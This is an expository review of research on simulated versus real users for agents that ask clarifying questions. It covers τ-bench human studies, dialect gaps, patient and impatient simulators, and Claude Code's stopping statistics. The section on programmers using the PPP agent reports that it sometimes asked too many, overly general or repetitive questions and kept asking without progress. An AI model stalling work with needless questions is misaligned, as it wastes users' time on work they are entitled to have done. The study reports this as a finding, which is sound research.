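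*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* built its simulated users from long written descriptions of photographs. Language models split each description into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and wrote a short request from the rest. The simulated user had the full description but was told never to volunteer a detail or to give an answer that the description didn't clearly support. After asking its questions, the agent wrote its own description of the image, and another model checked how many of the hidden details it contained.

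This makes scoring easy but makes the simulated user unlike a person. The simulator always replies, unless its developers program it to stop. It has the whole goal in writing, whereas a person may not have thought about the colour of a block until the builder asks. It never gets tired or annoyed, so it answers the tenth question as readily as the first. It may also invent an answer when a question goes beyond the written goal, as the personas Li and colleagues created for PersonaCUABench often did.

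Results can also depend on which language model plays the user. Sun and colleagues trained their PPP agent with GPT-5-Nano as the user and then tested it with four other models in that role. The agent's task score stayed between about 55 and 58, but its interaction score ranged from about 75 to 89. The simulator also judges how much effort each question takes, so some of this variation may come from the judging rather than the agent's questions.

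### People in place of τ-bench's customers

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents at an online shop and an airline. A simulated customer has written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. The agent has to find the order, follow the company's rules and update the database, and a program compares the database with the correct result.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Together, the participants covered each of the 165 tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

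The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one, so a developer who tested only with a simulator could overestimate the agent's success rate by as much as 14 percentage points. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to simulate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues say this is because those models had difficulty following the instructions, not because they were more realistic.

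The transcripts suggest why most simulators made the agent's job easier. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for the customer's name and ZIP code, and for the order number if they had it. One person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave further details when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered every part of the request in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The table compares real and simulated customers across all the tasks.

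| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Signs of uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The short messages probably matter most for clarifying questions, because a customer who types three words leaves a lot for the agent to ask about. The agent gets little practice at noticing gaps when customers volunteer everything.

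Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator matched people. If *M* is the simulator's rate for some behaviour and *H* is the human rate, then:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For polite messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. An overall index combines scores like this with measures of how closely the simulator matched people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic; GPT-5.1 did no better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator could match people's average politeness even if all its simulated customers were equally polite.

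Telling a simulator to behave more like a person had mixed effects. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back when the agent made mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the share showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, well above the 6% for real people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

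Simulators also tend to rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for how human-like the agent was and by 18% of the scale for its overall performance. People also judged as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's own program had marked as failures. The program may still have been right, because a customer can be satisfied without noticing a mistake in the database.

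The participants were role-playing from written instructions and were not buying anything for themselves. They probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted than many real customers do, so the study may understate how much real requests leave out.

### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators represent some groups of people better than others. They used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each.

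With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, compared with 50% with the simulator. The overall difference was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded in 39.0%. The average gap across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

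How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains some of the first gap. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Luck is a weaker explanation for the gap on the three-out-of-five tasks, but there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

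| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulator, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English (SAE). The difference in success between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rate was 33.4% for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for SAE speakers, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the SAE speakers were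 White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. The researchers link the higher figure for people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and instructions that participants followed only in part. A well-chosen question might have caught some of these problems, but a developer who studied only simulated failures would see fewer of them. The 62.2% figure may overstate how often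 real customers are at fault, because they have no written instructions to overlook.

Small changes to the simulator can also change which tasks look hard. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use polite words sparingly, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The change made the simulator better at predicting the agent's success with Indian and Kenyan participants and with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worse at predicting it with Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

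### Patient and impatient users

Simulated users can also stop answering if their developers program them to. The team behind *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with a patient simulated user and another copy with an impatient one. The patient user answered every question. The impatient user answered a random number of questions, *p*, and then asked for the result:

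*P*(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b* / *B*)^1.5

Here *B* is the largest number of questions the agent may ask. If *B* is 4, the user stops after one question 12.5% of the time and answers all four 35% of the time.

The table shows what share of the hidden details the agents recovered. In the second and third columns of results, the agent had to ask one question for each hidden detail until the user stopped answering. In the last column, it could decide when to stop asking.

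| Training | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user | Impatient user, agent free to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% | about 13% |
| With a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| With an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 57.7% |

Both kinds of training helped a great deal. Most of the gain came from better questions, since training made little difference when the agents couldn't ask any. Training with an impatient user gave no clear advantage, even when the agent later faced impatient users. The researchers had thought it might teach the agent to ask the most valuable questions first. It may have failed to do so because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the agent gained little by asking about the important ones first.

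The researchers then had 76 people test the model trained with a patient user. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one. The model asked a question at every turn until the person stopped.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
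|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered about two fewer questions per round with the trained model, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. Counting only the questions would therefore overstate how much effort the training saved. People still finished about a minute and a half sooner, and the resulting images were slightly closer to the photographs.

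The participants also differed from both simulated users in stopping earlier when the questions were better. The impatient simulator's limit didn't depend on what the agent asked. The researchers suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulators could imitate this.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. A program computed the similarity scores, which may not match how satisfied people were with the images.

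### Programmers try the PPP agent

Sun and colleagues tested their PPP agent with 33 people who had programming experience. They had trained the agent with rewards for asking easy questions and following users' preferences. The participants worked on 100 software problems with each of three agents: the PPP agent, the same 36-billion-parameter model without this training, and GPT-5. Participants didn't know which agent they were using. Each session began with a short, vague message, and participants rated the agent at the end.

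The PPP agent asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two. Participants thought the PPP agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions, and often complained that the other agents asked too few. The PPP agent's overall rating was 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the untrained model's 3.45.

The PPP agent solved 71% of the problems and the untrained model solved 70%, so the PPP agent's higher rating probably reflects how it dealt with people. GPT-5 solved 85%, but participants rated it only slightly higher than the PPP agent, which suggests that they cared about more than whether the agent fixed the problem.

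Participants still found some of the PPP agent's questions too general, too numerous or repetitive. When they couldn't provide a detail, the agent sometimes kept asking without making progress. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although it had asked hardly any during training with the simulator. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between simulated and real users in how much effort a question takes.

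Participants could see the full problem description and the correct solution, so they could answer questions that someone reporting a real fault might not be able to.

In both this study and the one with photographs, working with the agent was the participant's main job. A household robot might have to interrupt someone who is cooking or looking after a child, and a question could then cause problems beyond the time it takes to answer.

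### How often deployed agents stop to ask

The best public figures on agents in everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A blog post by the software company Cosmic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

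Claude Code stopped for a variety of reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request, though some of the choices between approaches may also have involved preferences the user hadn't stated.

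In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting something. The agent may have asked too few questions in some of these cases, but the figure doesn't separate missing information from ordinary mistakes.

Experienced Claude Code users relied more than new users on correcting the agent as it worked. They let it run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. This approach suits programming, where people can undo many mistakes before anyone else sees them.

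Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into categories. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026 and may not apply to newer models or to agents that do other kinds of work.

### What developers' rules say about asking

In the same report, Anthropic says "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks" and encourages other developers to do the same.

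OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, quotes an earlier heading, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The commentary lists this as a guideline, the kind of rule that other instructions override most easily.

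OpenAI does not want agents to ask about every gap in their instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which it published in March 2026, says an agent is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Under this rule, an agent might choose the font for a draft without asking, but should be more careful about deciding who receives the email.

The behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in PersonaCUABench broadly fits this rule, since it asked more often on tasks that involved sending, booking or changing something than on tasks that only involved gathering information. However, users had left out more in the information-gathering tasks, where it asked less often.
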